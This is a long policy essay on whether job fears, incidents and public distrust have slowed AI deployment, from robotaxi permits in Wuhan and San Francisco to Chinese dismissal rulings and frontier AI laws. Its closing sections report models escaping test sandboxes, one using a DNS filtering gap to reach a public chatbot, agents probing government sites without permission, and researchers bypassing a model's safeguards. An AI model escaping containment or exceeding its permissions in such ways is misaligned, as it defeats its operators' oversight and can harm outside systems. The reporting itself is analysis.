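- **1 April:** Apollo Go's customer service confirmed that the company had suspended all rides in Wuhan. It is unclear whether officials had ordered this.
- **14 April:** Three ministries told local governments to inspect their own road-testing programmes "in light of recent safety events", as Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reported.
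- **29 April:** Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves without anyone ready to take over.
- **Late June:** Regulators finished their review of the industry.
- **21 July:** The company Momenta announced a permit to test robotaxis in Shenzhen, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026).
- **3 August:** Passengers could again hail Apollo Go cars in three Wuhan districts.

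The permit freeze, like the one in 2024, is known only from unnamed sources. Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Robotaxi companies' shares fell on the news, and none of the companies that commented denied it. The freeze kept every company from adding cars, starting tests or entering another city. Services that already had permits could continue, and Pony AI said its cars were running normally in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

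The return was also cautious. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reports that the first new permits covered only tests, not commercial rides without a safety driver. In Wuhan the cars came back to outlying districts with simpler roads, and users in one of those districts waited a long time without getting a ride. On 18 August Apollo Go added a warning to its app that the technology was still being tested and that a network failure, a power cut or hacking could interrupt a trip. Ordering a ride counts as accepting those risks.

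### Whether the 2026 freeze was ordinary safety regulation

A hundred cars stopping in traffic is dangerous, and even a regulator indifferent to public opinion would want to know why they stopped. In *Robotaxis are autonomous taxis*, Hu treats the freeze as an overdue safety audit and points out that a fleet-wide failure is more like an infrastructure breakdown than a faulty product.

The regulators' other work supports this reading. The industry ministry had published a draft safety standard for self-driving systems in February, before the outage, and its consultation closed on 13 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology closes consultation on safety requirements*. The version completed in June requires a car to cope by itself with a lost connection, which people suspected was the fault in Wuhan. In August legislators began to consider a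 draft road traffic law that would require a driverless car to pass a test of the traffic rules before it can be registered. Manufacturers would be responsible for any offence a car commits while driving itself, unless they can prove that the system was not to blame.

Bloomberg's sources, however, said the outage had "alarmed" the authorities, and Bloomberg describes Beijing as weighing safety and public resentment over job losses against its wish to beat the United States. The Ministry of Public Security was one of the three ministries at the April meeting, but this is weak evidence that the authorities feared unrest, because the ministry also runs the traffic police.

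In December 2025, a robotaxi run by the company Hello dragged a pedestrian underneath it in Zhuzhou, a smaller city than Wuhan, and two people reportedly went to hospital. Hello's service there stopped, but there was no reported freeze on permits elsewhere. The Wuhan outage injured nobody but led to a national freeze. If officials had based their response on injuries, they would have reacted more strongly to the Zhuzhou accident. They may have been more worried by blocked ring roads that anyone could see and film in Wuhan, a city of 14 million people.

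An engineer could defend the same choice, because a fault in shared software might stop cars in every city at once. The safety problem was therefore probably enough to cause some kind of freeze, and alarm about disorder probably broadened it. Neither amounts to public distrust of robotaxis. There is no sign of a popular campaign to ban them that spring, and users in Dongguan, where Apollo Go had also paused, complained about losing the service.

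### Cruise in San Francisco

In August 2023 California's utilities commission voted three to one to let the robotaxi companies Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city government had objected, and its fire chief had complained that the cars got in the way of fire engines. Activists had been disabling the cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. None of this changed the result, because the state, not the city, decides who may run robotaxis.

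A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. Within a day, the DMV told Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about six metres. On 24 October, 22 days later, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

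The DMV said that Cruise had at first shown it video of the collision but not of the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that Cruise staff had tried to play the full recording over a poor internet connection and had not told officials what it contained. Cruise also paid a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal regulators a false report.

Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere two days after the suspension and then recalled 950 cars. It returned to a few cities in 2024 with people at the wheel. In December 2024, more than 13 months into the suspension, its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. General Motors cited the cost and growing competition.

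Cruise lost its permits because of the accident and its lack of candour. Waymo kept its permits, although it used similar technology in the same city and faced the same distrustful residents.

### Burned cars and a blackout

In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed a Waymo car and set it on fire. Twenty days later the utilities commission allowed Waymo to expand to Los Angeles and the suburbs south of San Francisco.

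On 8 June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, demonstrators smashed, painted or burned at least six more Waymo cars. Gioino (2026) reported that the grievance was partly about surveillance, because activists said the cars passed camera footage to the police. Waymo suspended service downtown to protect its cars, and did so again during later protests, but regulators imposed no restrictions.

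The closest American parallel to the Wuhan outage came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but many first sent remote staff a confirmation request, and a backlog formed. Some of the fleet's 800 to 1,000 cars blocked streets and obstructed emergency vehicles. Waymo halted the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

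City officials questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026, 72 days later. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, complained that police and firefighters had to move the cars themselves and were becoming "a default roadside assistance". Waymo updated its software. Gioino lists more incidents since then, including a Waymo car that blocked ambulances during a shooting in Austin, and notes that none had led to federal regulation. A bill to create the first federal safety law for driverless cars was still a draft in May 2026, and versions from 2017 and 2021 had failed.

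Waymo has sometimes stopped its own cars after a fault. It paused service in four cities because its cars kept driving into floodwater, according to a headline in Feedbagel's *China halts new robotaxi licenses after Baidu's autonomous vehicles cause traffic chaos*.

### Boston and New York

Unions have had more success where robotaxis are not yet legal. When Waymo began mapping Boston in 2025, using cars with human drivers, the Teamsters union and ride-hailing drivers demanded protection for their jobs. City councillors proposed an ordinance that would require a study of the effects before service could begin and a human safety operator in every driverless car. Waymo also needs the Massachusetts legislature to permit driverless service, so its opponents can try to stop it at either the city or the state level.

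A 1971 New York State law requires drivers to keep a hand on the wheel. New York City let Waymo test up to eight cars from August 2025 with a specialist in the driver's seat. In January 2026, Governor Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial robotaxi services outside the city. Taxi drivers and transport workers' unions opposed the plan, and she dropped it the following month because it lacked support in the legislature.

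Drivers' organisations very probably contributed to that defeat, although some legislators also had doubts about safety. The unions there needed only to keep an old law in place. In California, where driverless vehicles were already legal, the Teamsters persuaded the legislature to pass bills requiring a human in self-driving lorries in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed both.

### Speed, length and reach

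| Event | Days until officials acted | What stopped | For how long | Fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise accident, October 2023 | 22 | One firm's driverless cars in California | Never resumed | Up to 150 cars at once, then none |
| Anger in Wuhan, summer 2024 | Unknown, probably weeks or months | Baidu's new cars and cities, perhaps other firms' too | Several months | About 400 to 500, then over 1,000 by March 2026 |
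| San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | No suspension; hearing after 72 | Waymo's service in the city, by its own decision | About a day | 800 to 1,000 before and after |
| Wuhan outage, March 2026: local service | 1, if officials ordered it | Baidu's cars in one city | Four months, then a partial return | Over 1,000, then none, then an unknown number |
| Wuhan outage, March 2026: permits | 14 to the ministries' meeting, at most 29 to the freeze | New permits for every firm in China | About three months | Existing fleets of other firms kept running |

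The blackout and the Wuhan outage are the best pair to compare because the fleets were of similar size and both blocked traffic in a large city. Waymo was back the next day, while Baidu's cars were off Wuhan's streets for about four months and companies that had done nothing wrong could not expand. Here the Chinese authorities slowed a risky technology far more than the American ones did.

The causes differed, though. The power cut was outside Waymo's control, and the company explained within days how its cars had responded. Baidu's cars failed on an ordinary evening for reasons that nobody has made public, so Chinese regulators had better grounds for a long pause. If Waymo's whole fleet had stopped without explanation, California might well have suspended its permits, as it did with Cruise.

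The pause also did not extend beyond China. Baidu began road tests in two democracies, in Switzerland in June and in London in late July, according to FintecDaily. At the time, the Chinese government was still holding the company back, and its largest fleet sat under covers in Wuhan car parks.

### Which trigger moved regulators

Accidents and breakdowns brought the quickest responses in both countries. They led to the cut in Cruise's fleet, its suspension, the halt in Zhuzhou and the 2026 freeze, and they sped up the rules on driver-assistance claims. Most of these decisions would probably have been the same if the public had trusted the technology.

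Workers' anger explains the Wuhan freeze of 2024 and much of the resistance in New York and Boston, but it worked differently in each country. Chinese officials quietly held back permits and released them a few months later, after the uproar had faded. Wuhan's drivers, like the protesters in Lianyungang, had won nothing they could enforce. Opponents in New York had unions, allies in the legislature and a law that already favoured them, so their success could last longer.

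General distrust by itself seems to have done little to stop robotaxis. In an early 2025 survey by the motoring association AAA, 13% of American drivers said they would trust a self-driving car enough to ride in it, and about six in ten said they were afraid to. Waymo had about 250 cars in San Francisco when Cruise lost its permits, and about 2,500 nationwide by late 2025. A robotaxi company can ignore people who will never ride as long as enough others do. Distrust may still make officials less forgiving after an accident, but these cases can't show how much, because nobody knows how officials would have treated Cruise in a city where people liked its cars.

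Whether a slowdown makes people safer also depends on what prompted it. After an accident, regulators usually stop the company whose cars failed, though the Chinese freeze also stopped that company's rivals. Drivers who fear for their jobs have reason to oppose all robotaxis, and safe ones threaten their jobs more than dangerous ones do. Waymo's researchers found that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads. Waymo has an interest in that result, and the figure is imprecise because serious crashes are rare. But if it is roughly right, New York's unions have kept out a service that would injure fewer people than the taxis they are protecting.

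## Fear of losing jobs to AI as a limit on deployment

Taxi drivers could delay robotaxis because robotaxis need permits. But in both China and the United States, a company usually doesn't need anyone's permission to replace a translator or a programmer with software. Workers who fear for these jobs need another way to slow their replacement, such as labour law, a union, or enough visible anger to make the government put pressure on employers.

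### How job losses became a concern in Beijing

In early 2024 and again in early 2026, Sheehan asked roughly a dozen people who influence Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks by how much each worried them over the coming decade. They ranked AI's effect on employment sixth in 2024 and second in 2026, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the rest. He calls the exercise "very unscientific". The group was small, he did not pick it at random, and people may not have given their real opinions. Differences in who took part could explain part of the rise, but he saw the same change in official documents and state media.

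Before the Covid lockdowns, Chinese officials had good reasons to be calm about AI replacing workers. State companies laid off 25 million workers between 1998 and 2001, yet income per person grew about 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, so officials could reasonably expect AI to make most people richer too. But wages and hiring stayed weak after the lockdowns, which gave workers less reason to believe that they would find a better job if they lost theirs.

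Sheehan's contacts say the Wuhan taxi drivers changed officials' minds, though he finds the effect out of proportion to such a brief uproar. Employers may also have influenced officials. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Semafor, China's largest employers warned a vice premier in 2025 about what AI could do to their workforces, and he was "shaken". Some of the alarm may therefore have come from companies that were planning job cuts, before their workers knew about them.

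The Party also worries about the fear of unemployment itself, which can do damage even if few people lose their jobs. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026) reported that Chinese households already spend less partly because they are afraid of losing work. Anxious people may also complain online or protest. In March 2026 the *People's Daily* tried to calm them with a commentary on why AI was not stealing people's "rice bowls".

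### The promised document

Job losses appeared in one official document after another:

- **August 2025:** In the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), known as the AI Plus plan, China's cabinet called for assessments of the risk that AI applications pose to employment.
- **Later in 2025:** A standards body published guidance on how to assess the effect of generative AI on jobs. It was general and voluntary.
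- **January 2026:** The labour ministry promised an official document on AI and jobs, according to Xinhua's *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026).
- **March 2026:** The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national goals for 2026 to 2030, included a commitment to address AI's effect on employment.
- **June 2026:** In its employment plan for the same five years, the State Council ordered an early-warning system for job losses caused by AI.

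The June plan also told officials to be cautious about policies that would clearly shrink employment and to consider jobs when assessing investment projects. Ouyang Jun, a professor quoted in Caixin Global's *China's new jobs plan zeros in on AI, youth employment* (2026), called this a "very significant signal" but warned that it could conflict with other goals.

On 23 October 2026, the State Council's General Office published guidelines on AI and employment. They are very probably the document that the labour ministry had promised, issued by a more senior body, although neither seems to have confirmed this. The main provisions that could slow deployment are:

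- Officials should promote AI first in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill.
- They should carefully manage how widely, intensively and quickly labour-intensive industries adopt it.
- They should assess the risk to jobs when they review AI projects in fields where the state controls market entry, if those projects could cause large losses.
- Companies should try out an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers early and help them find other work.

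These provisions create no legal duties for companies. Zhang Ying (2026) points out in *人工智能就业风险审查* ("Reviewing AI's employment risks") that the guidelines contain no definition of a large loss, no method for assessing one and no penalties. She expects ministries and local governments to add detailed rules within a year or two. Project reviews could then become a real obstacle, especially for services such as robotaxis that already need approval.

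In 2025, Liu Qingfeng, the founder of the AI company iFlytek, proposed a similar wait of six to 12 months before layoffs. But the General Office set no minimum for its buffer period, so a company could presumably offer only a few weeks. The office also repeated the instruction to carry out the AI Plus plan in depth. Officials therefore have reason to slow the replacement of factory workers and to promote AI almost everywhere else.

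China's leaders have few other ways to protect people who lose their jobs. Xi Jinping has warned against "welfarism", which he thinks makes people lazy, and many local governments are deep in debt. Sheehan suspects the authorities see obstacles to layoffs as a way to gain time. Making employers keep or retrain their staff also costs the state less than supporting the unemployed.

### Why replacement by AI is not a ground for dismissal

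The best-known ruling concerns a man surnamed Liu, who collected map data for a technology company in Beijing. The company automated the work, abolished his department and dismissed him. It relied on Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law, which lets an employer end a contract if the "objective circumstances" behind it have changed so much that neither side can carry it out and the two can't agree on new terms.

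The arbitrators reasoned in three steps:

1. A change in objective circumstances must be unforeseeable and outside the employer's control, such as a natural disaster or a change in government policy.
2. The company had chosen to adopt AI for business reasons, so the change was within its control.
3. Article 40 therefore did not apply, and the dismissal was unlawful.

They ordered the company to pay ¥791,815 (about $114,000), according to Stephen G. in *China on AI Job Loss*. They added that an employer in this position should first try to change the contract, retrain the worker or find them another post.

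Beijing's labour bureau published the decision in December 2025 as a "model case". It was an arbitration decision, and such decisions do not bind Chinese courts. Scanlon overstates its authority by calling it a court ruling and comparing model cases to *stare decisis*, the principle that makes American courts follow precedent. A Beijing lawyer told Stephen G. that the decision would serve as a reference in the city and might influence arbitrators elsewhere, especially in the north.

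Courts in two cities in southern and eastern China have since used similar reasoning. In Hangzhou, a company paid a man surnamed Zhou ¥25,000 a month to check the output of AI models. It then offered him an ordinary operations job at ¥15,000 and dismissed him when he refused. The company admitted only during arbitration that AI could now do the checking. The court awarded him over ¥260,000, but more than a year after his dismissal he still had no comparable job.

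In Guangzhou, a company dismissed a graphic designer surnamed Wei after introducing AI drawing software. The judges noted that the company still employed other designers, had offered him no training in AI and had discussed only his severance pay. "Employers cannot shift the risks associated with normal technological updates onto employees," the judge wrote, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists*.

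These rulings give Chinese workers more protection than many Europeans have. A German company may normally dismiss someone whose job it has decided to automate, if it has no other suitable vacancy and chooses fairly among comparable employees. In the Beijing case, the dismissal was unlawful because the company had decided to automate.

### Ways around the rulings

Chinese law does allow some layoffs caused by technology. Article 41 of the same law lists "major technological innovation" among the permitted reasons for cutting at least 20 people, or 10% of the staff. The company must first try to change people's contracts, consult the union or the staff 30 days ahead, and report its plan to the labour authorities. A company may therefore find it easier to justify replacing a whole department than one designer.

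Companies can also attribute a dismissal to poor performance or a reorganisation, and judges then mainly check whether they followed the correct procedure. Zhang describes a team of ten whose work three people can do with AI. The job still exists, so it is hard to prove that AI replaced any particular one of the other seven. She worries that the rulings punish companies that admit why they are cutting staff and reward those that hide it.

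Many employers can avoid dismissals by letting short contracts expire, leaving vacancies unfilled or using agency workers. Employees may also avoid arbitration for fear that a record of it will put off future employers. Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University, told NPR that the Chinese state lacks the capacity to enforce its labour laws rigorously and has little interest in doing so. But a friend of Sheehan's said that workers often bring arbitration cases and win, so the law does deter some employers.

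The penalty is also modest. Employers generally owe one month's pay per year of service for a lawful dismissal and two months' pay for an unlawful one. Suppose a company replaces a worker who earns ¥10,000 a month with software that costs ¥2,000 a month. If she had worked there for five years, dismissing her unlawfully would cost an extra ¥50,000, which the company would recover in just over six months. In Wei's case, the company had already paid him ¥41,000 and had to add only ¥35,000.

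Companies may worry more about pressure from officials than about compensation. China's government has warned employers, particularly technology companies, not to cut jobs as they adopt AI, according to Bloomberg's *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights* (2026). Technology companies depend on the state for permits, contracts and goodwill, so they might obey even if no law required it.

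In Beijing in November 2025, an industry representative told Scanlon that Meituan had limited its use of driverless delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect Meituan's millions of couriers. If the account is true, this would be a clear case of officials slowing a deployment to save jobs. But the only source is one unnamed person, and Meituan may have had other reasons, such as the cost of the vehicles or their difficulties in traffic.

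Its competitor JD.com is openly preparing to replace couriers. In June 2026 it announced a plan to send 700,000 manual workers to vocational schools to learn to repair and maintain robots. Zhang reports that JD is expected to need only about 10,000 people for that work. The training may reassure workers and officials while JD brings in the robots, but most of the couriers will need to find other work.

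### American layoffs and American unions

Young Americans in office jobs may already be losing work to AI. Stanford economists found in 2025 that, since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology companies may explain part of the decline, although the researchers tried to account for such shocks.

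American law does little to stop companies from replacing workers with AI. In every state except Montana, employers can by default dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as they have no illegal motive such as racial discrimination. A federal law requires companies with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of large layoffs, whether or not AI caused them. It doesn't require them to retrain workers or offer them another job.

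Some states go a little further. New Jersey makes large employers pay a week's wages for each year of service in a mass layoff, so the worker in the example above would get five weeks' pay, compared with five months' in China for a lawful dismissal. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that report mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. In roughly the first year, none of about 160 companies reportedly said yes. The companies may have told the truth, but they had little reason to admit to replacing people with machines.

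Unions have imposed much stronger limits. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and its actors for 118. Under the writers' new contract, studios can't treat AI text as a writer's work or force writers to use AI, and they must tell writers if material they are given was generated by AI. The actors won the right to refuse digital copies of themselves and to be paid for any they allow. Studios can still use AI, but the contracts make it harder to cut writers' pay by using it or to replace actors with it without their consent.

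Chinese actors had no comparable protection as AI spread through the country's short drama industry. The number of live-action series made for phones fell by about 75% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, according to Chinese media reports cited by Chan and Fu. China allows only one national union organisation, which the Party controls, so performers could not have organised an independent strike like Hollywood's.

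Dockworkers on America's east and Gulf coasts got an even stricter contract. About 45,000 of them went on strike for three days in October 2024, and automation was the hardest issue to settle afterwards. That December, President-elect Donald Trump said the savings from automation were not worth the harm to workers. The contract, which runs until 2030, bans fully automated terminals and lets employers introduce partly automated cranes only if they protect or add jobs.

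China has several highly automated port terminals, including some in Shanghai and Qingdao. A democracy has clearly slowed port automation while China has adopted it, much as Sacks and Huang would expect. But a few thousand strikers at key ports can stop a country's trade, whatever the public thinks of automation. Most office workers cannot exert similar pressure, because only about 6% of private-sector workers in America belong to a union, and few programmers or translators do.

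### A works council in France

French employees can delay AI without striking. Companies with at least 50 staff must consult an elected works council before they introduce important new technology. At one company, managers started a trial of several AI tools before the council had given its opinion. The council sued, and in February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered the company to suspend the tools until the consultation ended. The judge treated the trial as a deployment because employees were already using the tools.

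The council could not veto them. Its opinion is not binding, and the law normally allows one month for it, or two if the council calls in an expert. Consultation delayed deployment, but the delay is short for a company that follows the rules from the start. It also lets employees ask for training or changes to the software before their managers commit to it.

### Whether any of this slows deployment

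Scanlon thinks China's concern for jobs may slow the spread of AI. This is plausible because a company that can't easily dismiss staff saves less by automating, so it may wait until the software is better or cheaper. Managers may also avoid a project that could end in arbitration or a call from an official. Small companies with thin profits are the most likely to hesitate, because they have less money for compensation and fewer other jobs to offer.

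Alternatively, protection against dismissal may change who bears the burden of AI but not when companies adopt it. An employer can install the software, keep its existing staff and stop hiring. The burden then falls partly on the employer and partly on graduates, who have no contract to protect. In China, 16.9% of people aged 16 to 24 who were not students were out of work in March 2026. Youth unemployment has many causes besides AI, but rules that protect only current employees do nothing to reduce it.

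The available numbers fit the second account better. The share of Chinese industrial companies that said they used AI models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025, according to the research firm IDC. Layoffs continued in the summer of 2026, after the rulings. Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing, told Chan and Fu that his boss had asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later the company dismissed him and about 160 colleagues.

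The protections may still have had an effect. Nearly all the growth IDC measured came before the Beijing decision was published, and adoption might have grown faster without the fear of unrest. Low wages can also slow automation for ordinary commercial reasons. A Chinese clothing manufacturer told *Nikkei Asia* that his automated production line stood idle because it cost too much to start up, and that his workers made better clothes.

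China also kept its AI Plus targets. Scanlon describes them as 70% adoption across key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but they are weaker evidence about jobs than that description suggests. In the Chinese text of the plan, the targets refer to the use of "new-generation smart terminals", AI agents and similar applications. A company can help meet them by giving its clerks AI assistants and keeping every clerk. Officials can therefore pursue the targets and discourage layoffs at the same time.

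In March 2026 Shujing He, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, judged that the Chinese government still cared more about spreading AI than about preventing job losses (Gulf Times, *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs*). The October guidelines put somewhat more emphasis on protecting jobs, but they are too recent to have had a measurable effect. If officials start refusing or postponing projects because of the new job-risk assessments, Scanlon's case will be much stronger. So far, the dismissal rulings have made some Chinese companies pay more to replace people, while the dockworkers' contract has kept American ports from installing the machines.

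## Whether public pressure reaches catastrophic risks

A dockworker knows which crane would replace him and which employer to strike against, but frontier models rarely present such a clear target. Specialists worry that these models could help hackers shut down power or water systems, help someone make a biological weapon, or escape their operators' control. If public anger isn't directed at these dangers, the fourth premise, that the slowdown affects risky uses of AI, fails for the risks that could kill the most people.

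### Why these dangers attract little anger

People protest most readily against visible, nearby harm that they can blame on someone. Data centres meet all three conditions. In a survey in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them.

Suppose a chatbot helps someone grow a dangerous virus. The conversation looks like any other on a distant server, and nobody falls ill for months. Investigators may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Every town is equally exposed, so none has a special reason to object. The victims' families would be angry, but too late to prevent the deaths.

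Cyberattacks do damage sooner, but even the victims can fail to notice them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic checked more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had got out of the test environment and into real computer systems. Two affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI again pauses frontier model training", 2026).

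Opponents also have few ways to object in advance. Megan Garcia could sue Character.AI after her son's death, but no court can compensate people for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. American law requires no permit to release a model, so worried people have no hearing to attend. A company or a government agency can withdraw a model within hours, but someone who works there has to notice the danger first.

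### What Americans fear and how they rank it

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though only about half of them were very concerned. It also found that 52% of Americans were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

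People can tell a pollster they are concerned about AI without treating it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted in late May and early June. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. About 25 of every 27 voters who expected extinction thought at least two other issues mattered more. Some of them may have meant the distant future, or answered without much thought. Either way, politicians can neglect this fear without losing many votes.

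More voters may rank AI highly now, because several models broke out of their test environments that summer and former employees' warnings spread widely. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Another poll found that 63% of Americans feared AI could end humanity. Senator Chris Van Hollen then said the country needed to "pump the brakes" until it had mandatory safeguards and testing (Common Dreams, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 2026).

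These fears have changed little in Congress so far. Senate talks on a bill to block unsafe models had stalled by the time Quinnipiac published its figures, and Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But they have little confidence in either party to manage AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), so voters who want such standards may not know which party to support.

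### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test whether a model could help cause mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage, keep a way to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

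Polls paid for by the bill's supporters found that large majorities of Californians favoured it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it less favourably in its own poll and found more people against it than for it. Many voters had probably never heard of the bill and were reacting to the pollster's description.

Governor Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and that smaller ones might be just as dangerous. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress had also opposed the bill.

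A year later Newsom signed SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents within 15 days and refrain from punishing employees who report risks, but it doesn't forbid them to release a dangerous model. Public opinion can't easily explain why Newsom rejected the first bill and signed the second, since most Californians seem to have favoured regulation in both years. The second bill required much less of the companies, and Anthropic endorsed it.

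New York's RAISE Act lost much of its force in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. The final law is close to California's, requires incident reports within 72 hours, and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

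Illinois went a little further in July 2026 with the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). The audits start in 2028. SB 1047 would have required them from 2026.

Researchers and safety groups raised most of the objections behind these laws and took them directly to sympathetic legislators. General distrust of AI probably helped, because legislators could vote for the bills without fear of annoying constituents. But it was too weak to save the provisions the industry disliked most, and none of the three laws is known to have stopped a release.

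### The order that withdrew two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

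The objection came from cybersecurity researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software flaws and potentially exploit them. Anthropic said the researchers' report had prompted the government's concerns, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

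The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day, but Mythos 5 went only to government-approved American organisations. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to approved customers temporarily.

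The government kept two of the world's most capable models from everyone for nearly three weeks because officials feared hackers. It would very probably have issued the order even without public distrust. The models had been out so briefly that the public could hardly have organised against them, and the same administration was trying to weaken state AI laws that most voters liked.

### OpenAI's pauses

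OpenAI has twice stopped training its most advanced models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused in August 2026 and moved staff and computing power to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment in which companies test AI.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. A model that was supposed to look up information could not reach a search engine directly. It found a gap in the sandbox's filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers, and used it to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it within another three. The company abandoned that training run. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* also linked the pause to other incidents in which AI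 agents had explored government websites without permission.

Training resumed on 1 October, according to OpenAI's "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026). The pause lasted 11 days and did not affect ChatGPT. Pausing training slows deployment only if it delays a product.

On 28 September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers thought the model too likely to take unauthorised actions to finish a task. The company's head of safety systems told Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was publicly available by early December.

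OpenAI's own monitors and researchers raised these objections, and its managers could act on them at once. Public alarm may have added some pressure. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that chief executive Sam Altman had discussed a joint pause with rival companies after the viral warnings and several resignations. OpenAI was also short of computing power, which can make it easier to pause training.

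The August pause is the best evidence that OpenAI didn't need public pressure, because it came three weeks before the warnings by Anthropic researchers that drew attention. The September pause would probably have happened anyway, although public attention may have encouraged OpenAI to explain it in such detail.

### Chinese official warnings

China's internet regulator, the CAC, oversaw the publication of an AI safety framework in September 2024, the same month in which Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The framework could not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0, published a year later, added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human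 control* (2026).

The frameworks are guidance and don't ban any model. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies followed them with more specific guidelines for AI agents. The agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and said that users should keep the final decision. Xi said in July that AI should "always remain under human control".

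The two frameworks also differ on jobs. Sheehan points out that the first referred only vaguely to new "views on employment", while the second predicted a significant fall in demand for traditional labour. The anger of Wuhan's taxi drivers came shortly before the first framework, perhaps too late to influence it, but it may help explain the change in the second. No similar outcry explains the stronger language on loss of control. Even the policy specialists Sheehan questioned in early 2026 ranked catastrophic risk far below job losses.

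On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), or "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance". Its author, writing as Qing Yuan, said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

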